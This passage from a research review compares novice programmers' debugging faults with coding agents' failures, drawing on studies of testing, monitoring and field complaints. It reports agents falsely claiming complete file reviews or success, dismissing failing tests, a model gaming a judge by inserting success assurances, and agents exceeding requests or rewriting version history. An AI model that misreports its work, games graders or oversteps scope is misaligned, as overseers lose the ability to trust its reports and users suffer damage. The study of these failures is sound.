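These numbers depend on labels that three language models assigned by majority vote. A person who independently labelled a sample agreed in 56 of 60 cases, but someone who wrote "unnoticed" every time would probably have agreed about as often. At the same rate of disagreement, about 65 of the roughly 980 stages that followed a failure would be labelled differently, which is more than the 50 in which agents were labelled as noticing the error. Agents almost certainly miss most of their earlier errors, but the repair rate of 34 in 50 is much less certain. The errors that agents noticed were also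 probably easier to repair than the rest.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

The agents did test their work. In 73.8% of stages, the last test they ran passed, but the hidden tests for the new behaviour failed in 47.3% of those stages.

A pass on the agent's own last test was almost no help in predicting whether the code was right. The outcome of the previous stage was a far better predictor. When the previous stage had succeeded, the code passed the hidden tests 70.2% of the time overall and 71.3% of the time when the agent's own last test had passed. When the previous stage had failed, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%.

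Strict hidden tests are probably not the main reason for this pattern, though they do produce it on SWE-bench. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests had passed and the hidden tests had failed. In 34, the description stated the behaviour that the first failing test checked. That behaviour followed from the descriptions in another 12 and from the project's existing code in the remaining 14.

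A more likely reason is that an agent bases its tests on the same misunderstandings as its code. Suppose the averaging function should count an absent student's mark as zero. An agent that overlooks this leaves absent students out of the average, then writes a test that does the same. For marks of 7 and 8 and one absence, the function returns 7.5 instead of the correct 5, and the test passes.

Failing tests didn't help much either. The agent's last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. This could be true in some cases, since the new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test. Agents could have checked by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

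Novices also trust weak tests too much, though they seem to write different ones. According to *How do students test software units?* (2021), students mostly test the "happy path", ordinary input that causes no errors, and tend to assume a program works if it handles the sample data. *Enhancing Software Testing Education* (2025) found the same bias in students' changes to their tests over two assignments. It counted 430 changes that avoided errors and exceptions, and 774 that renamed tests or inputs without improving what they checked.

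In the FeatureArc study, by contrast, agents' checks covered every stated requirement in 68.4% of stages. These stages passed the hidden tests somewhat more often than stages where the checks covered only some requirements (54.9% against 42.1%), so the happy-path problem hasn't disappeared. But covering every requirement doesn't help if a test's expected answer is wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code, checked every requirement and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. Just over half of these failures came from faulty logic or a misread description, and about a quarter from a missed case or unfinished work.

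Students and agents are more alike in where their tests come from. Students in the 2021 study based their tests on reading the code, and a test derived from faulty code tends to expect the faulty result. The agent that leaves out absent students has the same problem. In both cases, the test checks that the program does what its author thinks it should do.

### Why agents carry on without getting anywhere

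One explanation, which the FeatureArc results mostly support, is that agents can't tell that they have failed. Agents behaved almost the same after a failed stage as after a successful one. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, spent 15.0% of its tool calls on testing after a failure and 15.3% after a success. When agents did notice an earlier error, they usually repaired it without being asked, which an agent that cared only about looking finished would have had little reason to do. Recognising failure also seems to be hard in general, since a separate model that read Zhao and colleagues' runs as they unfolded missed most of the failures too. Agents that can't tell they have failed are like Fred, who kept going because the output seemed to be improving.

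This can't explain every false report, because some concern facts that need no judgement about code. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve 2026 models to review sets of files and say how much they had covered. All the files fitted within each model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet agents opened every file in only 32.1% of 1,140 runs.

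In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that it had left files unread. Together, these misleading reports made up 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 and 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest and highest rates. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Each agent always had access to the record of which files it had opened, but a model can write a report without consulting that record.

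The other explanation is that training rewards the appearance of completion. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. Suppose a grader accepts one in five false claims of success and never rewards an admission of failure. A model that has failed will then score better on average by claiming success, and training will make it do so more often, whether or not it can recognise the failure.

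Something like this happened in a related system, Qwen-AgentWorld, which Yang and colleagues cite. A model learning to imitate the output of an agent's tools began, during training, to add assurances of success to that output. This raised its scores from a judging model without making its predictions more accurate. Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models favour completing a task over honesty. These findings make the explanation plausible, but they don't show that training caused the false reports in any of the studies of coding agents.

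If false reports came only from confusion, some agents should also report failure when they had succeeded. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was wrong. This fits the training explanation, but the sample is small. Even if one in ten such reports were wrong, a sample of 21 would have an 11% chance of containing no wrong ones.

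The two explanations are compatible and probably apply to different behaviour. Failure to recognise errors better explains why agents build on broken code, while a reward for seeming finished better explains why they invent evidence and claim to have read files they never opened. Training might also cause agents to overlook their earlier errors, if it seldom rewards them for checking.

A variation on FeatureArc could separate the two. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a less demanding setting in which the user says only whether the last stage passed. If agents repaired most of their earlier errors after hearing that a stage had failed, the main obstacle would be noticing them. If they made a token change and again reported success, failure to notice would be a less likely explanation.

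## How far the comparison supports prediction

Predicting how agents will fail from studies of students takes an argument in several steps:

1. Novices show a certain fault when they debug.
2. Coding agents show the same fault.
3. The fault has the same cause in both.
4. So it will have the same consequences in agents, and the same remedies will work.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a remedy carries over only if it can act on the cause in both students and agents. Suppose a student and an agent both write a wrong loop because neither knows how Python counts positions. A teacher who explains the rule may well fix the student's problem for good. An agent that reads the same explanation during one task will start the next task without it, unless its scaffold saves notes.

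### How solid the student evidence is

Some of the student evidence is thin, such as the counts of undone fixes from 22 schoolchildren and the think-aloud analysis of three men.

The broadest finding, that novices rarely debug systematically, recurs across research methods. In *Novice Reflections on Debugging*, Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly (2021) examined students' beliefs about their own debugging and found that few worked systematically. Some were satisfied with that, while others wanted to be more thorough. In later think-aloud sessions, Whalley and colleagues saw students fix on one possible cause and move to another only after ruling it out or getting stuck. They note that only one participant in the study by Fitzgerald's group mentioned considering alternatives.

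We can be fairly confident that novices debug unsystematically, but much less confident about how often they commit any particular fault. We can therefore use student research for ideas about which faults to look for in agents, but not to estimate how often agents commit them.

### Agents with equal results work differently

To say that "coding agents" show a fault is to treat them as one group. In November 2026, Badertdinov and Golubev tested how alike they are using 60 pairs of about equally successful agents. Both agents in a pair used the same scaffold with different models, and their solve rates on at least 50 shared tasks differed by at most one percentage point.

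The study compared each pair on six measures: the number of actions, the share spent exploring and reading, edits to the program itself, test runs, immediate repeats of a failed action, and actions after the last productive one. A difference counted if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 on at least three.

The same agent also varies from run to run, so some of these differences could be chance. As a control, Badertdinov and Golubev split one agent's repeated runs into two halves and compared the halves as if they came from different agents. The halves differed on at least three measures only 0.78% of the time. They differed on at least one measure 30.5% of the time, close to the 26% expected from six independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each.

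The control shows that the agents do differ, but the differences may be small, because with enough runs even a small difference can produce an interval that excludes zero. Agents with equal solve rates may differ partly because they solved different tasks. That can't explain all of it, since in some pairs the agents worked very differently even on tasks that both solved in all five runs.

A coding agent's behaviour can change a lot without any change of model or scaffold, whereas a teacher might need months to get a student to reread their code before handing it in. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised it from low to extra high for Claude Opus 4.8, the average run grew from 31.3 to 54.4 actions. The share of runs in which the agent tried to review its changes after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Little of the extra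 work was wasted, as the number of actions after the last productive one fell slightly.

Newer models don't consistently take more or fewer actions than older ones either. In one scaffold, runs averaged 47.2 actions with Claude Opus 4.6, 33.2 with Opus 4.8 and 47.6 with Opus 5. With OpenAI's models, the average fell from 24.4 for GPT-5.4 to 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A useful prediction therefore has to specify the model and its settings.

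An agent's model seems to affect which tasks it solves more than its scaffold does. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured how often two agents agreed, meaning that both solved a task or both failed it. Agents that shared a model but not a scaffold agreed on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), 85% to 88% with Claude 4 Sonnet (2025), and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Agents that shared a scaffold but not a model agreed on 47% to 88% of tasks.

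The low end of that last range mainly reflects how much better one model is than the other. In the SWE-agent scaffold, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%. Even if Claude 4 Sonnet solved every task that Claude 3 Opus did, their results would differ on 51.5% of tasks, so they couldn't agree on more than 48.5%. The change in the gap between scaffolds' solve rates is more informative. The gap shrank from 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5.

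A defender of the comparison can reply that each agent at least works in a consistent style across projects. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised the working style of each of 111 agents in eight numbers that left out success and run length. Using these numbers to match each agent's runs on half of the projects with its runs on the other half, they picked the right agent 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Not all agents had worked on the same tasks, which may have made the matching easier.

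This consistency makes prediction easier in general, but it doesn't particularly support predictions based on studies of students. An agent's runs from last month are probably a better starting point for predicting how it will behave next month.

Agents also differ from people in how they adjust to the problem. Djengo, the best of the three students in the think-aloud study, became more systematic as the problems got harder. By contrast, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checks however large the required fix was, and weak agents spent 12% to 19%.

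### Whether the causes are the same

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar cause. Shu and colleagues say that their warning signs can't explain exactly why a particular run failed. Researchers partly attribute novices' faults to limited working memory, emotion and lack of experience, and it isn't clear that agents have an equivalent of any of these.

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Whalley and colleagues suspect that a program with many functions can exceed it. Djengo arranged his windows so that he could see everything relevant and ran the program after every change, which left him less to remember. Hugin, the weakest of the three, made several changes before running anything.

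A model's closest counterpart to a student's working memory is its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take as input. A program that overwhelms a first-year student fills only a tiny part of a modern context window, though a model may use long inputs badly, so its practical limit could be lower than the official one. But context limits don't explain why 2025 models spoiled nearly correct fixes about as often in short runs as in long ones, or why 2026 agents left files unread when all of them would have fitted in the window.

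Emotion matters a good deal when students debug. Gale and Sentance note that struggling with errors can quickly become aggravating, perhaps more so for younger learners. The nearest thing to evidence of a similar effect in agents is *Trust Over Fear* (2026), which varied the motivational wording of an agent's standing instructions across nine debugging scenarios. With one wording, the agent revised its hypotheses six times, while the baseline agent never revised its first idea. Nine scenarios are very few, and the result can be explained without anything like a mood, since text about patient work may make a model more likely to produce patient work.

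Students also learn from their mistakes. Most agents run on a model whose training has already finished, so a mistake in one task does not prevent the same mistake in the next. Some scaffolds save notes between tasks, but *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) cites research showing that old and new notes compete for the limited space in the context window. An agent could therefore keep making a mistake that a student would have stopped making by the end of term.

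Novices and coding agents also lack different kinds of knowledge. Leandro, the student who put a second colon in his `if` statement, didn't know enough Python. Recent models rarely have that problem, but they start most tasks knowing little about the project, and their false claims are most often about how its existing code behaves.

On the whole, the causes of students' and agents' faults look different. The strongest argument for the comparison is that some faults come from the situation rather than the programmer. When a second bug hides the effect of a correct fix, anyone who looks only at the final output has a reason to doubt the fix. A weak test will pass wrong patches from students and agents alike. Predictions based on the situation can carry over even if a student's mind and a language model have nothing in common, while predictions based on frustration or half-remembered syntax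 probably can't.

This reply has a consequence that researchers can check. If the situation causes a fault, experienced programmers should show it as well.

### Professionals also guess and get fixes wrong

In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues gave 27 real bugs to 11 professional software engineers and one researcher. The bugs came from `find` and `grep`, two command-line programs whose combined 36,000 lines of code were unfamiliar to the participants. For each bug, participants received a short report and a failing test, and had about 45 minutes to explain the cause and write a patch.

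Of the 290 submitted patches, 282 (97%) made the failing test pass. Two researchers then reviewed the code and judged only 182 (63%) correct. Of the 108 wrong patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the bug, 19 treated a symptom, and 7 changed something they shouldn't have, such as an outside library.

One of the bugs shows how a wrong patch can pass a test. The command `find -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, but it listed files exactly two days old. The function that read the minus sign also moved on to the next character, so when the program called it again, it read only the 2. One wrong patch moved back to the sign only if the sign was a minus. That patch would pass a test that uses `-2`, but `-mtime +2`, which should list older files, would still be broken.

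In the study by Böhme and colleagues, about 85% of the participants gave essentially the same diagnosis for the average bug. Only 63% of the patches were correct, so some participants evidently understood a bug and still got the fix wrong. The students in the study by Fitzgerald's group nearly always fixed the bugs they found, but a change to a short program can break less. Böhme and colleagues also applied a stricter standard than most agent benchmarks do, because their reviewers could reject a patch for a reason that no existing test would reveal.

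The participants may not be typical. The researchers invited 89 engineers, and only 12 completed the two to three days of work.

Professional developers also guess when they debug. Li and Coblenz's *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* covers 12 experienced developers working on 17 debugging tasks in their own projects. The researchers observed seven of them directly, and the other five had streamed their work online. None of the 12 stated a formal hypothesis. In 9 of the 17 tasks, they tested a fix and then had to return to diagnosis. One developer who couldn't get access to the relevant code described having to "go by intuition" and use "trial and error".

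Some professional edits would probably count as random under the strict definition of a random edit, because many of the developers' speculations were too vague to predict what a test would show. The developers differed from tinkerers more in what they did when they were unsure. On average, they spent 57% of their time working out what was happening and only 13% writing fixes. One had several possible causes in mind but deliberately worked through the program layer by layer before checking any of them. These habits may be a little better than usual, since the developers knew that people were watching.

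Novices may not be the right comparison for agents. Böhme and colleagues first tried their experiment on five graduate students who considered themselves advanced or expert in C, the language of both programs being debugged. Together, the students submitted five patches in seven hours. One professional later fixed all 27 bugs in 21.5 hours. Current agents routinely work on projects of this size, which most first-year students couldn't debug.

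The usual classroom debugging exercise may also be too easy for agents. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) planted single-line faults in existing programs and asked agents to find them with and without a debugger. Its subtitle describes the task as "at the accuracy ceiling" for frontier models.

A late-2026 coding agent is probably most like a capable programmer on the first day with an unfamiliar project. A fair test would be to give agents the same 27 bugs and have people review the patches without knowing who wrote them, though the published fixes may be in some models' training data. Research on students still has the big advantage that teachers have spent decades trying to correct the faults.

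### Whether the remedies carry over

Teaching students a debugging procedure doesn't ensure that they will use it. The three students in the think-aloud study had practised one in class a few weeks earlier, but none worked systematically. Their course had also covered tracing code and using a tool that displays a program's memory step by step, but none of them traced code on paper or opened the tool. Whalley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students felt that systematic strategies slowed them down and lacked the confidence to use them without help.

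Following the steps of a debugging process may not be enough to fix a bug. Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly (2021), in *Analysis of a Process for Introductory Debugging*, used paper exercises to lead students from a bug's symptoms to a hypothesis. Most students could identify the likely problem from a single failing test, but they were much less able to locate it in the code or find a fix.

*PRIMMDebug* (2025), which describes a teaching aid for secondary schools, reports positive initial results from teaching a systematic approach to debugging. Whalley and colleagues also list several experiments in which training helped, and much of that training included debugging practice.

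Agents seem to have the opposite problem, because they follow instructions but often gain little from them. Many projects now include a file, such as AGENTS.md, that tells agents how the project works and how to test it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four agents with models from 2025 on 438 tasks. With these files, the agents explored and tested more, and the cost rose by over 20%. Files written by models lowered the average solve rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness, although its sample was too small to rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points.

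These files mostly describe a project, however, and don't teach a debugging method. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested something closer to one, an instruction to reproduce the bug first. It gave agents reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Trying to reproduce the bug should have shown the agents that it was gone. But the instruction barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone (65.0% of cases without it and 65.5% with it), and GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. Telling agents explicitly that they could decline to make a change worked better, but they then left some real bugs unfixed.

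Longer instructions don't reliably help. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the SWE-agent scaffold, whose instructions run to about 350 characters, with OpenHands, which sets out an eight-phase workflow in 5,602 characters. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of tasks with the short instructions and 70.4% with the long ones. The difference was much larger for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 33.6% with the short instructions and 53.0% with the long ones. The two scaffolds also have different tools, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference.

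Reminders during a run are more effective at changing agents' behaviour. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested software that detects problems such as repeated searches and sends the agent a message. They ran three models on 90 bugs, without help and with each of four kinds of help, for 1,350 runs in all. When the software correctly detected an unproductive stretch of work, the agent made a real change of approach in 61.6% to 90.9% of cases. Short reminders did best overall, and more elaborate help sometimes did worse. But the agents fixed about as many bugs with help as without it.

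If an agent drops a bad habit and still fails as often, the habit was probably more a symptom of the agent's trouble than its cause. Alternatively, the reminders may have come too late to save the run.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, compared instructions with training on the same open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They first asked the agent to review its patch up to three times by reading the code and running tests. Between 78% and 85% of these reviews changed no code. With review, the agent solved 36.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt without review, and used more than four times as many steps.

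Agents had more success when software enforced a check by running the agent's own test twice, once with the patch and once without. A test that passes both times gives no evidence about whether the patch worked. For example, the faulty averaging function returns 5 for the marks 0, 6 and 9, and so does the correct one, because skipping a 0 doesn't change the total. A search that used this check solved 52.8% of the tasks, compared with 46.8% for eight independent attempts, and took about half as many steps. Without the check, the search solved 47.4%.

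After watching children play a debugging game, Liu and colleagues recommended a very similar check, which was to see whether each edit had its intended effect. This advice seems to suit agents too, at least when the software helps them follow it.

Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model in two stages. They first taught it to imitate selected earlier runs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for writing correct patches and tests that rejected incorrect patches. The table shows the results on 270 tasks that weren't in the training data.

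| | Solved on first attempt | Wrong patches its tests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 30.0% |
| After imitation | 35.2% | 27.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 12.6% |

When training rewarded only correct patches, the model solved 39.6%, so better testing accounts for part of the gain but not most of it. The median number of assertions (statements that make a test fail when a result is wrong) rose from 0 to 11 per test during training.

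Agents, like students, may need practice more than lectures, but the two kinds of practice are very different. A student does a few dozen exercises and understands the teacher's comments, whereas training adjusts the numbers inside a model according to its scores. This model was also much weaker than the leading models. It solved none of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, before or after training, and the study doesn't show whether stronger models would gain as much.

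### How the predictions turned out

The table scores ten predictions that someone could have drawn from the student research. A prediction about a fault counts as borne out if the fault appears in agents at a notable rate and is associated with failure. The last two predictions and the one about clearer error messages concern remedies, so they count as borne out if agents respond as students did.

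These verdicts benefit from hindsight. Writing the predictions down before the next generation of models appears would be a more demanding test.

| Prediction from novices | Verdict for agents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They edit at random and do worse for it | Partly borne out. It fits some 2023 and 2024 models, but several 2026 agents usually got their first edit right in runs that reached a correct patch | Weak, because the studies didn't measure what agents expected an edit to do |
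| They accept a wrong fix because a weak test passes | Borne out, including in 2026 models | Strong |
| They undo a correct fix when another bug hides its effect | Partly borne out. Agents do break correct patches, but perhaps for other reasons | Strong that it happens, very weak on the reason |
| They hold on to a wrong hypothesis | Partly borne out in 2025 models, in 4% to 24% of failed runs depending on the definition | Moderate |
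| They misread error messages | Not borne out as a common cause of failure in 2025 models | Moderate, because the categories overlap |
| Clearer error messages help them little | Not borne out. More specific feedback helped models from 2024 to 2026, with some exceptions | Strong for agents, but the student result was inconclusive |
| Finding the cause is harder than fixing it | Borne out for 2026 agents in large applications | Moderate, because a model judged whether agents had found the cause |
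| Some give up when they get stuck | Mostly not borne out. 2025 models usually carried on | Weak, because the agents often didn't know they were stuck |
| They don't use a procedure they have learned | Not borne out. 2025 and 2026 models often follow instructions but gain little | Moderate |
| Practice with feedback makes them better | Borne out for one open model | Weak for stronger models |

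## What this means for agents working unsupervised

By late 2026, coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and sometimes they finish much larger ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had carried out a migration (the same kind of change made throughout a program) in 50 million lines of code at the payments company Stripe in a day. The work would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

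Finishing a task is easier than producing code that other programmers will accept. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change into the project.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats correct code as the minimum and also grades its quality, so the 49.1% doesn't mean that half of the patches had bugs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an earlier version of the benchmark did this with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour and damage to existing features.

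Agents do worse by this standard than by tests alone. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks would get about 30% of its patches merged. METR points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The result is weak evidence of what an agent can do with a reviewer, but a fair guide to what these agents produced without one.

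An unsupervised agent takes many steps that no person reviews before they take effect. How many such steps are reasonable depends on how often agents make mistakes, who or what would notice them, and whether the damage can be undone.

### How long agents run without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long each turn of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026. That cutoff then fell somewhat.

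Anthropic concludes that users give agents less freedom than the models could handle. It bases this partly on an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, so there is good reason to check the agent's work.

New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That shift seems sensible, but watching works only if the user can see that something is wrong, and a silent failure like GPT-5's website in the wrong folder gives no sign.

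A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Half of the decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs came by step 7, so ten actions may be enough for an agent to go badly wrong before the user next replies.

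Both sets of Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out non-interactive use, where agents are least supervised. Anthropic says that such use is a substantial share of activity.

### Another model as a monitor

Another model could monitor an agent when no person is watching. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 300 failed and 300 successful runs by 2025 models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of each run, cut off at various points, and asked it to judge whether the run had already passed lock-in. It made 2,659 judgements without access to the runs' outcomes.

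The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of failures when given the name of the task and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It also gave almost no advance warning. The median alarm came at lock-in, and the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures earlier.

The requirements helped much more with some failures than with others.

| Type of failure | Caught with task name only | Caught with requirements |
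|---|---|---|
| Something outside the agent blocked it | 38% | 42% |
| The agent acted on a false premise | 15% | 32% |
| The agent lacked the capability | 12% | 30% |
| The agent neglected a requirement | 3% | 22% |

An agent that can't reach a server will probably produce a string of errors, which a monitor can recognise without being told what the task is. But a monitor can detect a neglected requirement only if it has been given that requirement. For example, if an agent wrongly leaves absent students out of an average, a monitor told only that the task is to average marks will see no problem.

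When given more information, the monitor might just have been predicting failure whenever a task was difficult. Zhao and colleagues reject this explanation because the monitor still raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when failures are rare. Half of the runs in this test had failed. Suppose instead that 100 runs in 1,000 fail, and that the monitor flags 29% of the failures and 3% of the other runs. It would raise 29 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so only about half of its alarms would indicate real failures. It would miss the other 71 failures.

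An alarm at lock-in can still be useful, because most agents continue well past that point and stopping them would save computing. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that 12.4% of all the computing in their study was used on 55 tasks that no agent solved. Starting over might also succeed, as it did for some of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues restarted.

Flagging agents that edit early, another proposed warning sign, would give many false alarms with recent models.

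### What developers complain about

In benchmark runs, nobody objects to what the agent does. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had made public. In these sessions, GPT-5.4 found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Two people checked 200 of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

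| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or its behaviour | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.87% |

Some episodes involved more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

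Research on novices would not have predicted the most common complaint about coding agents, which is that they do more than they were asked to. In one example, a developer asked for a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Debugging exercises seldom limit how much students can change, so studies of novices offer little to compare with this behavior.

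Misdiagnoses are more like the faults in the student studies. Tang and colleagues attributed 41.01% of them to agents acting before they had gathered enough information about the project. For instance, some agents blamed the cache (stored copies of earlier results) when a particular file had caused the build failure. Vessey's less expert programmers also settled on a cause before they understood the program.

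Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The study makes agents look worse at self-correction than they are, because it counted an episode only if a developer had objected. If an agent noticed its mistake before anybody complained, the episode would usually be missing from the data. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark runs, most of the agents that succeeded had recovered from a mistake with no developer to point it out. The field data show that developers often had to correct agents, but not what share of all mistakes needed a person to correct them.

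In 90.50% of episodes, the mistake only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as a rewritten version history or the deletion of work the developer hadn't yet saved to it. These shares are rough, since GPT-5.4's severity judgements matched the human ones in only 64% of a sample.

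Tang and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that agents are safe, because developers were there to stop problems from spreading. The data can't show what would have happened without those developers. The nearest comparison is between agents inside a code editor and agents on the command line, which tend to receive broader tasks. Damage was slightly less common on the command line (7.7% of episodes against 9.0% in editors), but when it occurred, it more often affected outside systems (7.82% of damaging episodes against 1.60%) and the project as a whole, such as a live website (31.03% against 12.70%).

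The number of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but constraint violations and false reports made up a growing share of those that remained. Both are troublesome in unsupervised work, because a person who isn't watching the agent has to rely on the instructions given at the start and the report at the end.

### Automatic corrections at Meta

Meta has tried to correct its coding agents automatically. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often the agents misbehaved in about 43,000 runs by Meta's developers. Classifiers found at least one problem in 29.2% of the runs. The agent failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14.02%, made unrequested changes in 6.62% and got stuck in a loop in 5.21%.

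Wink has a second model read the run at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If the model finds one of these problems, Wink adds a short correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation. In one run, the user asked for a particular code review tool, but the agent began to read through the code by itself. Wink told it to use the tool, and it did.

Nanda and colleagues report high recovery rates across 10,554 runs in which Wink stepped in.

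| Problem | Recovered, one correction | Recovered, several corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 94.29% | 73.78% |
| Tool failures | 91.63% | 87.92% |
| Departures from the instructions | 87.83% | 78.52% |
| Overall | 90.93% | 79.07% |

An agent counts as "recovered" here if a judging model, given the next 15 steps, classified the problem as stopped and the agent as making progress. The agent may still have failed to complete the task correctly. Some agents would also have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues noticed that when a correction arrived late, the agent had sometimes already solved the problem.

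A separate experiment gives a better estimate of the effect by comparing runs in which Wink only detected problems with runs in which it also sent corrections. Wink found a problem in 18.61% of its checks without corrections and 15.14% with them, a reduction of about a fifth. This is much smaller than the recovery rates suggest, partly because corrections can't prevent a problem from appearing the first time.

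Meta also turned Wink on for half of its traffic for 15 days. In that half, engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, and the agents processed 5.3% less text. Both reductions were statistically significant but modest, and most sessions probably needed no correction anyway. The trial didn't measure whether the finished code was better, and engineers may step in less often simply because a run looks tidier. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with similar reminders, agents changed their approach but fixed about as many bugs as before.

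Wink is best suited to problems that show in the agent's behaviour, such as reading the same file repeatedly. It would have had little evidence of a problem when GPT-5 was building its website in the wrong folder.

### Ten dependent changes

Small risks add up when nobody checks the work along the way. Suppose an agent makes ten changes, each building on the last, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a defect that goes unnoticed. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one hidden defect.

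A check that catches half of the defects reduces the risk to 2.5% per change. The chance of at least one hidden defect is then:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22

The same formula shows how far apart reviews can be. The table assumes the person in charge will accept a risk of up to 20% between reviews.

| Chance of an unnoticed defect per change | Changes between reviews |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 |
| 2.5% | 8 |
| 1% | 22 |

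A 5% failure rate per stage is optimistic for large changes. In the FeatureArc study, Claude Opus 5.5 failed the first stage of 16.4% of the features. At that rate, two stages would carry a 30% risk of at least one failure, so the person would need to review every stage.

These figures assume that a defect in one change doesn't affect the chance of a defect in another. The 40% figure requires only that the risk stays at 5% as long as every earlier change was sound. Agents in the FeatureArc study failed more often after an earlier failure, which would raise the number of defects in a run but not the chance of having at least one.

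Even this weaker assumption fails when one false belief affects several changes. Suppose an agent is writing a program for school reports, and in 5% of runs it wrongly believes that absent students don't count towards averages. In those runs, the belief causes one defect in each of the ten changes, and there are no other defects. Each change still has a 5% chance of a defect, but the chance of at least one defect in a run is also 5%, rather than the 40% it would be if defects were independent. A run that goes wrong has ten defects, compared with an average of about 1.2 when defects are independent.

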